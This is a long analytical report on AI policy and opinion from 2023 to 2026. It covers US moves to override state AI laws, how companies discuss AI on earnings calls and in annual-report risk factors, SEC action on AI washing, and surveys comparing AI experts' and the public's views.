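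House leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill. Trump supported them, warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". When this failed too, he signed an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws. In it, Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and called for a federal law to override state laws, with exceptions for child safety and states' own use of AI.

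The table sets out how the main American documents described opportunity and danger.

| Document | Opportunity | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's veto, September 2024 | "the promise of this technology to advance the public good" | "a major catastrophe", but also "a false sense of security" from the wrong rules |
| White House order, January 2025 | "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" | "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" |
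| Vance in Paris, from Roll Call, February 2025 | "a new industrial revolution" | rules that "could kill a transformative industry" |
| *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" | red tape, rival countries and "novel national security risks" |
| White House order, December 2025 | "trillions of dollars of investments" | "excessive State regulation" |

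The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Congress had still not passed an override by late November 2026. Pressure still had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

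Many scientists did not turn to the abundance story either. Hinton and Bengio both signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The public was no more hopeful than before. In Pew's surveys, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### Five explanations

If money and lobbying caused the turn, officials should have changed position after companies approached or paid them, and changed more than officials whom nobody approached. Researchers would need to match donations and meetings to votes to test this, but the available evidence is mostly about motive and timing. OpenAI and business groups campaigned against SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Andreessen backed Trump's 2024 campaign, and another venture capitalist, David Sacks, became the White House adviser on AI. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* suggests that venture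 capitalists favour freely available models partly because these help the start-ups they fund catch up with the leaders.

But rich donors did not all want the same thing. Musk, who spent over $250 million to help elect Trump, had supported SB 1047. And the Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban on state AI laws that the industry's allies wanted. Business influence seems to have worked better on a single governor or president than on senators voting in public. The super PACs that AI investors founded in August 2025 came too late to explain most of these events.

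For the White House, at least, rivalry with China looks more like a useful argument than the main motive, though it appears in nearly every Trump administration statement on AI. If it were the main motive, policy should have shifted after Chinese advances, and leaders should have been willing to give something up to stay ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model on 20 January 2025, but Republicans had promised six months earlier to repeal Biden's order. On 8 December 2025, Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to China, although his own plan had called for denying adversaries advanced computing. Three days later he cited the race with adversaries as a reason to override state laws. The rivalry also existed in 2023, when Sunak responded by inviting China to Bletchley Park.

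The change of government best explains why American policy moved so suddenly and why "ideological bias" became one of the dangers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats and foreign leaders shifted too. Newsom, a Democrat, issued his veto before the election. Biden signed an order on 14 January 2025 to build infrastructure for America's "economic competitiveness" in AI, as Counsel Stack also records. Macron was president of France throughout, and Britain's shift came under a centre-left government that had replaced a conservative one.

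The lack of a visible disaster can't by itself explain the turn to the abundance story, because there had been no disaster in 2023 either, when governments were alarmed. It does fit how politicians behaved, which was roughly to act on harms they could see and postpone the rest. Newsom signed bills on known risks and vetoed the one on catastrophe, and senators defended state laws by talking about fake videos and robocalls. Alarm may fade as time passes without the feared event, but testing that would take more than one case.

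The last explanation is that the safety movement lost its reputation or split internally. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded effective altruism, was convicted of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit, two weeks before the OpenAI crisis. Opponents used both events against the movement. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* links the safety camp to Bankman-Fried and accuses it of "detachment from reality". But Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed in November 2022, just before the movement's most successful year. The explanation would be stronger if officials had named the scandals as a reason for changing course, but neither Newsom's message nor Trump's orders mention them. The split among scientists over SB 1047 probably did more damage, because it let Newsom reject the bill without seeming to reject science.

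No single explanation covers both the United States and Europe. The election explains the sharp break in Washington, but the governments that turned to the abundance story, whatever their party, also wanted a share of the investment boom. Newsom cited the number of AI companies in California, Macron offered electricity, and Starmer offered sites for data centres. Competition for investment explains more of these cases than rivalry with China does, and it fits the dates better.

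### Stated policy and private belief

Leaders can change what they say without changing what they think. Altman, who had asked senators for regulation in 2023, told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have become less afraid of AI, or he may have been just as afraid but seen that the new government would not welcome regulation. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democrats in Congress, had already noticed a gap between his words and his company's conduct. In August 2024 they wrote to him to ask about reports that OpenAI stopped employees from raising concerns, and reminded him of his own warnings about AI.

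To measure private belief, researchers would need confidential surveys that asked the same leaders the same questions over several years, or internal messages like those that lawsuits sometimes reveal. The survey of local officials comes closest, but it stopped in 2023. Documents from the shift toward the abundance story hint that fear survived it. Newsom agreed that catastrophe was possible when he vetoed a bill, and Trump's officials admitted in their plan for winning the AI race that nobody fully understands how the leading models work, though neither needed to make these concessions.

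## What companies tell investors: promise on earnings calls, warning in annual reports

Investors often hear both stories about AI from the same company. In its February 2024 annual report, Meta warned that its AI projects might not succeed and that this could hurt its business and reputation. On an earnings call that July, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that AI was improving recommendations on Facebook and Instagram and could create advertisements for businesses. He also said Meta's assistant was on track to become the most used in the world by the end of the year. This account of the call comes from a computer-generated summary in Butters (2024), *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Cited “AI” on Earnings Calls*.

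### The call and the report

Most large listed companies hold an earnings call every three months. Executives present the latest results and answer questions from analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. No American law requires these calls, and executives largely choose what to emphasise. Many executives are paid partly in shares, so they gain if investors come to believe AI will make the company more valuable.

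Publicly traded American companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In its risk factors section, they warn investors of things that could harm the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) notes that a false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC penalties, shareholder lawsuits or even criminal charges. A company may have to defend itself in court if it leaves out a danger that later materialises, but it is rarely penalised for warning of something that never happens. Lawyers therefore tend to include too many warnings rather than too few.

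The warnings in annual reports also make it legally safer for executives to be optimistic on earnings calls. Under a 1995 Act, shareholders generally cannot sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company presented it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Executives can give these warnings on a call by referring listeners to a written document, usually the annual report. The Act does not protect false statements about the present, such as a claim that a product already uses AI when it doesn't.

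### Calls that mention AI

FactSet, a financial data company, searches the transcripts of earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. It counts the calls on which anyone said "AI". It uses the index's current members, even for earlier years. FactSet later revised several counts slightly upwards, probably because some companies reported late and the index's membership changed. The table gives the revised counts where they exist.

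| Results for | Calls citing "AI" |
|---|---|
| Second quarter 2023 | 180 |
| Third quarter 2023 | 152 |
| First quarter 2024 | 211 |
| Second quarter 2024 | 210 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 247 |
| First quarter 2025 | 210 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 292 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 314 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 334 |
| First quarter 2026 | 337 |

S&P 500 companies cited AI on 337 earnings calls between 15 March and 11 June 2026, the most in ten years, according to Butters (2026), *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*. The average over the previous five years was 164. Almost every information technology company mentioned AI (97%), but so did 92% of financial companies.

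Growth had nearly stopped by then. The 337 calls were 68% of all calls held in the period. In March, *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2026) had also reported 68%, or 331 of 485 calls.

The number of companies mentioning AI fell to 210 in early 2025, according to *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2025). Tariffs were the big news that season. *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reports that the word "uncertainty" came up on 415 calls about that quarter's results and on only 201 two quarters later. Executives talk about what investors are asking about, which that season was trade, so the temporary drop probably doesn't mean they lost faith in AI.

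The number of earnings calls that mention AI measures how much attention the subject gets, not how optimistic companies are about it. A call counts whether managers promote their AI products or deny that AI will destroy their business. Because transcripts include questions, a call could count even if only an analyst mentions AI.

A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of 490,000 calls found a surge in talk about AI productivity but not in the productivity itself, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study*. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, although its effects are not clear in economy-wide figures. The executives could still be right, because some companies could save a lot of money with AI before enough of them did so to move a national statistic. But much of the promise is still about the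 future. In a survey of 200 finance chiefs that Estrada describes, 66% expected a significant return on AI within two years, while 14% reported meaningful value so far.

### Share prices

FactSet also compares the share prices of companies that did and did not mention AI on their latest call. In December 2025, those that mentioned it were well ahead for the year, as Butters (2025) reported in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*. By March 2026 they were behind, and by June they were ahead again.

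| Calls about | Average price change measured over | Cited AI | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2024 | January to mid-September 2024 | +12.2% | +8.6% |
| Second quarter 2024 | July to mid-September 2024 | +4.1% | +6.1% |
| Third quarter 2025 | January to early December 2025 | +13.9% | +5.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | January to 10 March 2026 | +1.5% | +5.6% |
| First quarter 2026 | January to June 2026 | +13.1% | +7.7% |

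The comparison can't show that investors rewarded talk of AI in 2025 or punished it in early 2026.

The calls behind the December 2025 figures took place between 15 September and 4 December, but the price changes are measured from the start of the year. Most of that period had passed before the first call, so remarks on the calls cannot have caused the earlier gains. The gains could also have prompted the remarks, because a company whose shares have risen on demand for AI has good reason to talk about AI.

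The two groups differ in much more than what executives say. Nearly all technology companies are in the group that cited AI, so if technology shares fall for any reason, such as higher interest rates, that group will do worse. The result also depends on the starting date. The 2024 figures in the table cover the same companies and end on the same day, but the companies that cited AI were ahead when measured from January and behind when measured from July.

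A few very large winners can also pull the average gain well above the median, or middle, company's gain, as happened in the first half of 2026. Shares of companies that cited AI rose more on average than those of other companies, but their median gain was 5.5%, against 6.2% for the others. To find out whether talk of AI moves prices, researchers would have to compare price changes in the hours around calls at similar companies with equally good results.

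### Annual reports that warn about AI

Three sets of figures describe the rise of AI in companies' risk disclosures, each for a different population.

*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), by The Conference Board, a research group whose members are mostly businesses, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Fortune (2025) gives the 2024 share as 58% and adds that the researchers count robotics and automation as AI. An earlier Conference Board release, *New Study*, gave 72% for 2025, based on filings available by mid-August. Companies that file late in the year may account for much of the difference.

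Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies, nearly the whole American market, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and recorded which section each appeared in. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. When the researchers checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. But a mention in the risk section is not always a warning. Of 495 sentences they read closely, they set aside 51 as headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI".

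In Britain, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) studied 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Among the 339 reports from early 2026, it was 66.4%, though the companies that report early may not be typical.

| Population | First figure | Latest full year |
|---|---|---|
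| S&P 500 companies | 12% (filed in 2023) | 83% (filed in 2025) |
| Companies filing a US Form 10-K | 4% (covering 2020) | 43% (covering 2024) |
| Reports by UK-listed companies | 2.8% (published in 2020) | 41.2% (published in 2025) |

Most reports that cover 2024 came out in 2025, so the latest figures describe roughly the same moment. The S&P 500 contains only very large companies, so the gap between 83% and 41.2% does not show a difference between America and Britain. Once smaller American companies are included, the two countries look almost the same. Within Britain, companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, disclosed AI risks much less often than those on the main market. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) also reports a clear rise in these disclosures after 2023 among large British and continental European companies.

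### How the British study sorted its reports

Jaworski and Sutton used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to read passages that would have taken people months. Their method had four steps:

1. A program searched each report for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or the name of an AI product, and extracted each match with two paragraphs on either side. This produced 24,189 passages.
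2. The model labelled each passage. A passage could describe the company's own use of AI, a risk, an outside supplier or an actual harm, or mention AI only in general terms. To count as a risk, it had to attribute some possible damage to AI.
3. The model sorted the risk passages into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and effects on the workforce.
4. It rated each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. The researchers' example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", which would fit almost any company. To be substantive, a passage had to explain how the damage could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or targets. Their example is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a stated date.

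To check the model, one person labelled 474 passages from 15 companies, then looked again at every case where the model disagreed. This person judged that 101 passages described a risk, and the model found 97% of them. The model labelled about 120 passages as risks in total, but only 82% of those labels were correct, leaving about 22 mistakes. One mistaken passage is enough to put a report in the risk group, so 41.2% may be somewhat too high, but errors of this size could not produce a fifteenfold rise.

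The model was much less reliable at identifying the type of risk. Jaworski and Sutton measured agreement by dividing the number of categories that the model and the person both chose by the number that either chose. The average score for risk categories was 0.33, which is what a passage would score if the model picked cybersecurity, regulation and reputation and the person picked only cybersecurity. The researchers think that many of the model's extra labels were valid, but there was only one human reader, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

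Only 4.3% of the reports published in 2025 had substantive AI risk disclosure, or about one in ten of those that mentioned an AI risk. This measure is strict because each report takes the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counts as boilerplate. Even so, most companies almost certainly wrote very little about AI risk that an investor could use.

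### The risks companies name

British companies most often worried about competitors, followed closely by cyberattacks and technical failures.

| AI risk | Share of UK reports, 2020 | Share of UK reports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and competition | 1.7% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| Operations and technical failure | 1.6% | 24.2% |
| Regulation | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Reputation and ethics | 1.3% | 15.9% |
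| Suppliers | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| False information, including deepfakes | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Environment | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The Conference Board found that reputational damage was the AI risk S&P 500 companies disclosed most often in 2025. It appeared in 38% of companies' filings, compared with 20% for cybersecurity. Forty-five companies warned of harm to their reputation if an AI project failed to deliver, and 42 warned of mistakes in front of customers, such as a chatbot giving wrong or offensive answers. Forty said that AI would make cyberattacks larger or more sophisticated, 41 cited changing regulation, often the EU's AI Act, and 24 mentioned intellectual property disputes. In the wider American market, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found legal and competitive risks most often. The rankings differ partly because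 each team drew up its own categories.

Risk factors describe harm to the company, which often differs from the harm that worries the public. A bank that replaced half its staff with software might report it as a saving. That may be why so few British reports mention the workforce, even though 75% of the 130 executives in a Conference Board survey expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years.

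Company filings rarely mention the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counted 29 companies that had mentioned artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work, in SEC filings since 2023. Some of those mentions may well be hopeful rather than warnings. The scarcity of warnings is weak evidence of what executives believe about the danger, since a shareholder gains nothing from a warning about an event that would ruin every other investment too.

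Disclosures of actual harm are even rarer. Jaworski and Sutton found only seven reports in their collection that described a specific incident of AI causing damage. Either few companies had suffered an incident that mattered to investors, or companies preferred not to mention such incidents.

### AI washing

A company can also mislead investors by falsely claiming to use AI or exaggerating what its AI can do. Regulators call this AI washing, after "greenwashing", which means making false environmental claims. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, warned against it repeatedly. The SEC told companies to define what they mean by AI, describe risks specific to their business and have evidence for their claims.

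The SEC announced its first penalties for AI washing in March 2024, when two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, it found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how often people had to step in to complete orders, but it imposed no fine. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that overseas workers had manually completed purchases that Saniger said were automated.

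All of these companies were much smaller than those in the S&P 500, and all the cases concerned what a product could do at the time. An executive who predicts that AI will double profits in five years is much harder to punish, because the SEC would have to show that the executive did not believe the prediction. Enforcement therefore discourages false claims about products but has little effect on broader promises of abundance.

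Shareholders have also sued, in some cases accusing companies of saying too little about AI's risks. More suits may follow. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* found that 444 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI in their reports for 2024, up from 55 for 2019. Lawyers can later compare each mention with what happened, and a company's easiest defence is to add another warning.

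### Belief, caution or imitation

A company may list AI as a risk factor because its leaders fear AI, because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, or because a competitor's report included a similar warning. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) says that drafting risk factors is inherently defensive and often influenced by what similar companies have written, and that the risk factors do not necessarily show what a company considers its greatest risks.

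The wording of the reports mostly suggests that companies warn about AI out of caution and imitation rather than fear. A frightened company would presumably explain what it feared and what it was doing about it, and few do. Companies have also added warnings much faster than expertise. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI risks rose from 12% to 83%, but still only 2.7% of their directors had disclosed expertise in AI. Executives in the Conference Board's survey most often named cybersecurity as their company's most significant AI risk (58%), whereas reputation was the risk disclosed most often in S&P 500 filings.

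The timing of the warnings is harder to attribute to lawyers alone. The release of ChatGPT, which affected the United States and Britain at about the same time, probably persuaded many boards that AI mattered to their business, and their lawyers then wrote the warnings. American regulators were also pressing companies to say more about AI, and companies had earlier said too little about climate change and cybersecurity until regulators pushed them. But warnings rose just as steeply in Britain, where the SEC has no power over most listed companies and the law had required reports to describe the main risks since long before ChatGPT.

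In American annual reports for 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. They may have copied the warning from other companies, or they may face risks from AI without using it themselves. A property company can lose money to a criminal with a cloned voice, and a publisher can lose its readers to a chatbot.

A bare mention of AI probably shows only that a company thinks investors or a court would expect one. A company gives stronger evidence of real concern when it describes a particular danger and has spent money addressing it. Jaworski and Sutton repeat a concern from earlier research that even the wording may become a less reliable guide, because companies can now have generative AI write these passages.

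## Experts, executives and the public compared, 2023 to 2026

Surveys are a better guide to what people in the AI field believe than companies' annual reports, which are shaped by lawyers. Several teams have used surveys to compare AI specialists with the public. The most careful comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) of the Pew Research Center. They surveyed 5,410 American adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year.

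Pew drew its experts from people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Respondents had to confirm that they lived in the United States and worked on AI or a related subject. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so the experts could include people who study AI's harms. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population. Nobody knows the make-up of the expert group, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and those figures describe only the people who replied.

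| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
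| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

A third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them. The low 17% figure for the national effect also excludes people who expected equal good and bad effects or were unsure.

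The two groups wanted much the same things from government, but 62% of the public and 53% of the experts lacked confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

Experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public about jobs. 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The experts may have followed driverless vehicles more closely. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

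The groups may also have had different things in mind when they answered. Pew's Eileen Yam said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while only 27% of the public thought so. She also said that 51% of experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

### Men and women among the experts

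Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The gap was smaller among the public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to be more excited than concerned (53% against 30%) and to expect to benefit personally (81% against 64%).

Judging from these figures, about three-quarters of the experts were men, which explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. If half the experts had been women, about 50% of the sample would have been positive instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Women in the expert sample were also more hopeful than men in the public.

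### A wider gap over benefits than over harms

In the Pew figures, experts and the public disagree much more about how AI might benefit them than about some of its risks. Other surveys mostly show the same pattern.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% thought the risks are greater, compared with 57% and 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. While 36% of the public did not think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, fewer than 1% of the researchers shared this view. But when both groups picked likely harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

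Comparing researchers from 92 countries with the British public is a little awkward. But the researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest, so nationality probably doesn't explain the gap.

The pattern is clearest in an earlier study. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) asked scientists at American institutions how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, on a scale of 1 to 7, and compared their answers with those of 2,700 American adults. Scientists rated the five benefits an average of 0.9 points higher than the public did. The largest differences were for strengthening the economy (5.2 against 3.7) and improving health (5.3 against 4.0). For the five risks, which included job losses, inequality and threats to liberty, the average difference was almost zero.

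Bao and colleagues later published a version of this study that sorted people into five profiles. O'Donovan and colleagues report the shares below.

| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive: high benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical: high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous: middling on both | 28.8% | 45.9% |
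| Indifferent: low on both | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Similar shares of scientists (50%) and the public (47%) saw high risks, counting both the sceptical and the ambivalent. But 62% of scientists saw high benefits, counting the positive and the ambivalent, compared with only 26% of the public. The typical scientist in this study expected both a lot of good and a lot of harm.

The exact shares depend on the sorting method. In Bao's dissertation, which applied a different method to the same survey of scientists, 21% were sceptical, more than twice the published figure. The average ratings involve no sorting, so they are safer evidence.

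The German team that asked 1,100 people about 71 statements on AI's future also asked 119 academic AI experts, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups' answers. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the experts rated the average statement 20.5 points higher for benefit than the public did, and 15.4 points lower for risk. With so few experts, the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. The experts' overall rating of the average statement was still slightly negative, at −4.0%, compared with −19.7% for the public.

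Perceived risk and perceived benefit were also less strongly correlated among experts in this study (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). If the affect heuristic explains this correlation, experts seem to rely on that heuristic less.

### How likely, and how bad

The strongest evidence that the groups disagree about harms comes from a survey that asked only about dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered American voters. It covered 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, from discrimination and loss of privacy to terrorist attacks and human extinction. Participants used separate sliders to rate how likely each harm was and how serious it would be.

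Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more serious than the experts did. The gap was about twice as large for seriousness as for likelihood, which may help explain why Bao, who asked only about likelihood, found no difference over risks. Both groups ranked the dangers similarly. They considered catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but far worse if they happened. Voters gave catastrophes a higher chance than experts did.

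More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage AI's risks, but voters were more supportive of slowing or pausing development. Experts and the public can therefore agree on stricter regulation, as they did in Pew's survey, and still disagree about whether to delay AI.

Some of Brauner and colleagues' statements show how much depends on the particular harm.

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
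|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +56.5% | +45.7% | +2.9% | −33.5% |
| independently drives automobiles | +60.2% | +68.9% | +50.0% | +3.6% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | +18.1% | −50.8% | −45.8% |
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | −80.8% | −43.4% |
| divides society | +43.8% | +42.4% | −78.1% | −40.1% |
| supervises our private life | +61.1% | +55.6% | −66.7% | −50.6% |

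In the row on jobs, experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they rated the prospect as roughly neutral, while the public rated it as clearly bad. Telling the public more about the technology, as the deficit model recommends, would not settle that disagreement, which may arise because academics picture dull work disappearing and office clerks picture losing their income. The result can be consistent with Pew's finding that only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, because AI could destroy many jobs and create as many others.

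Experts rated a divided society and surveillance more negatively than the public did. Part of this gap may be due to experts giving more extreme ratings in general. Each statement also had only about 25 expert ratings. Oddly, the public rated the destruction of humanity at only −43.4%, little worse than a divided society. Some members of the paid panel may have answered carelessly or not taken the statement seriously.

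In the study, experts and the public largely agreed about which prospects were better and which were worse. The correlation between the two groups' overall ratings across the 71 statements was 0.86. The word "radically" therefore goes too far in the title of Petrova's July 2026 news report on the study, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

Together, the surveys suggest that experts and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its harms, though they still disagree about some harms. Their views are closest on damage that is already visible, such as misinformation, misuse of data and biased decisions. The public is clearly more worried than experts about lost jobs, loneliness and loss of control.

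### Why so few researchers named extinction

The UCL survey also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 free-text answers into about 50 categories, and only 3.4% were about existential risk. Yet in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

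These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Suppose each of 100 researchers thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that criminals will use it to do serious damage. All 100 might name crime as their main worry. In that case, a survey like UCL's would find that 0% are most worried about extinction, while a survey like Grace's would find that they give it an average probability of 10%.

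The format of the question also affects the answers. A question about the probability of extinction raises the idea and requires a number, even from people who have never thought about it. An open question records what comes to mind first, which is more likely to be something in the news or in the researcher's own work. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those are reasonable grounds for not reading its figures as reliable forecasts. But they go too far when they present their own 3% as a corrective to concern about long-term dangers, since a person can take a danger seriously without ranking it first.

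The 3% figure should also be compared with the other categories, since even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Most researchers would still be more worried about something else, mainly what people will do with AI.

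### Who answers, and who pays them

Most of the experts these teams invited did not reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%. That rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. Bao's response rate was 8%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered 8,000 researchers a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and 120 (1.5%) agreed. Brauner and colleagues invited their own academic contacts and asked them to pass the invitation on.

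A low response rate makes a survey misleading only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, as when enthusiasts are more likely to reply. Suppose half the invited researchers are enthusiasts, and 10% of them reply compared with 5% of the others. The overall response rate is then 7.5%, similar to UCL's, but enthusiasts make up two-thirds of the sample.

Only a stronger bias than that could produce the whole gap. If AI researchers had the same views as the British public, 57% of them would think the benefits at least balance the risks. For the survey to show 87%, researchers with that view would have to be about five times as likely to reply as everyone else. For Pew's question on the national effect, hopeful experts would have to be about six times as likely to reply as the rest. Biases that large are hard to believe. Bao also compared people who replied to the first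 email with those who needed reminders and found no significant differences in age or gender, which is mildly reassuring.

In the survey of 18 risks, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Researchers received an email with the subject line "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", which probably appealed to those already worried about such risks, while voters saw an advertisement for a survey about "societal issues". If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the true gap between experts and voters is wider than the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues found.

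Financial interest is harder to rule out, but comparing experts in companies with those in universities gives a partial test. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Company researchers in the UCL survey were also more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much. But interest does not shape every answer, since 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers in the UCL survey wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's text or images.

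This test probably understates the effect of self-interest, since university researchers also gain grants and status when AI does well. People who find AI exciting are also more likely to make a career of it, and none of these surveys can separate the effect of experts' knowledge on their views from the effect of their earlier enthusiasm.

### Old answers and a newer survey

The expert figures are also old. The scientists in Bao's study answered in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and Bao compared their answers with public opinion data from early 2020. Gruetzemacher's experts answered in 2023, and Pew's and UCL's in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted. Yet the paper still uses the 2023 expert survey as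 its benchmark for the probability of catastrophe.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the views of 76 people working in AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, surveyed in 2025. Among the public, 83% considered AI's present effect on society negative, compared with 46% of those working in AI. When asked about the future, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect. The share who saw no net benefit in any of the areas listed, which included health care, research and education, was 56% among the public and 21% among practitioners.

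About half of these practitioners thought AI was doing more harm than good, a much more negative view than Pew's experts held in 2024. The study is too weak to show whether experts have lost confidence since then. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap between the groups fits the earlier studies better than the absolute levels do.

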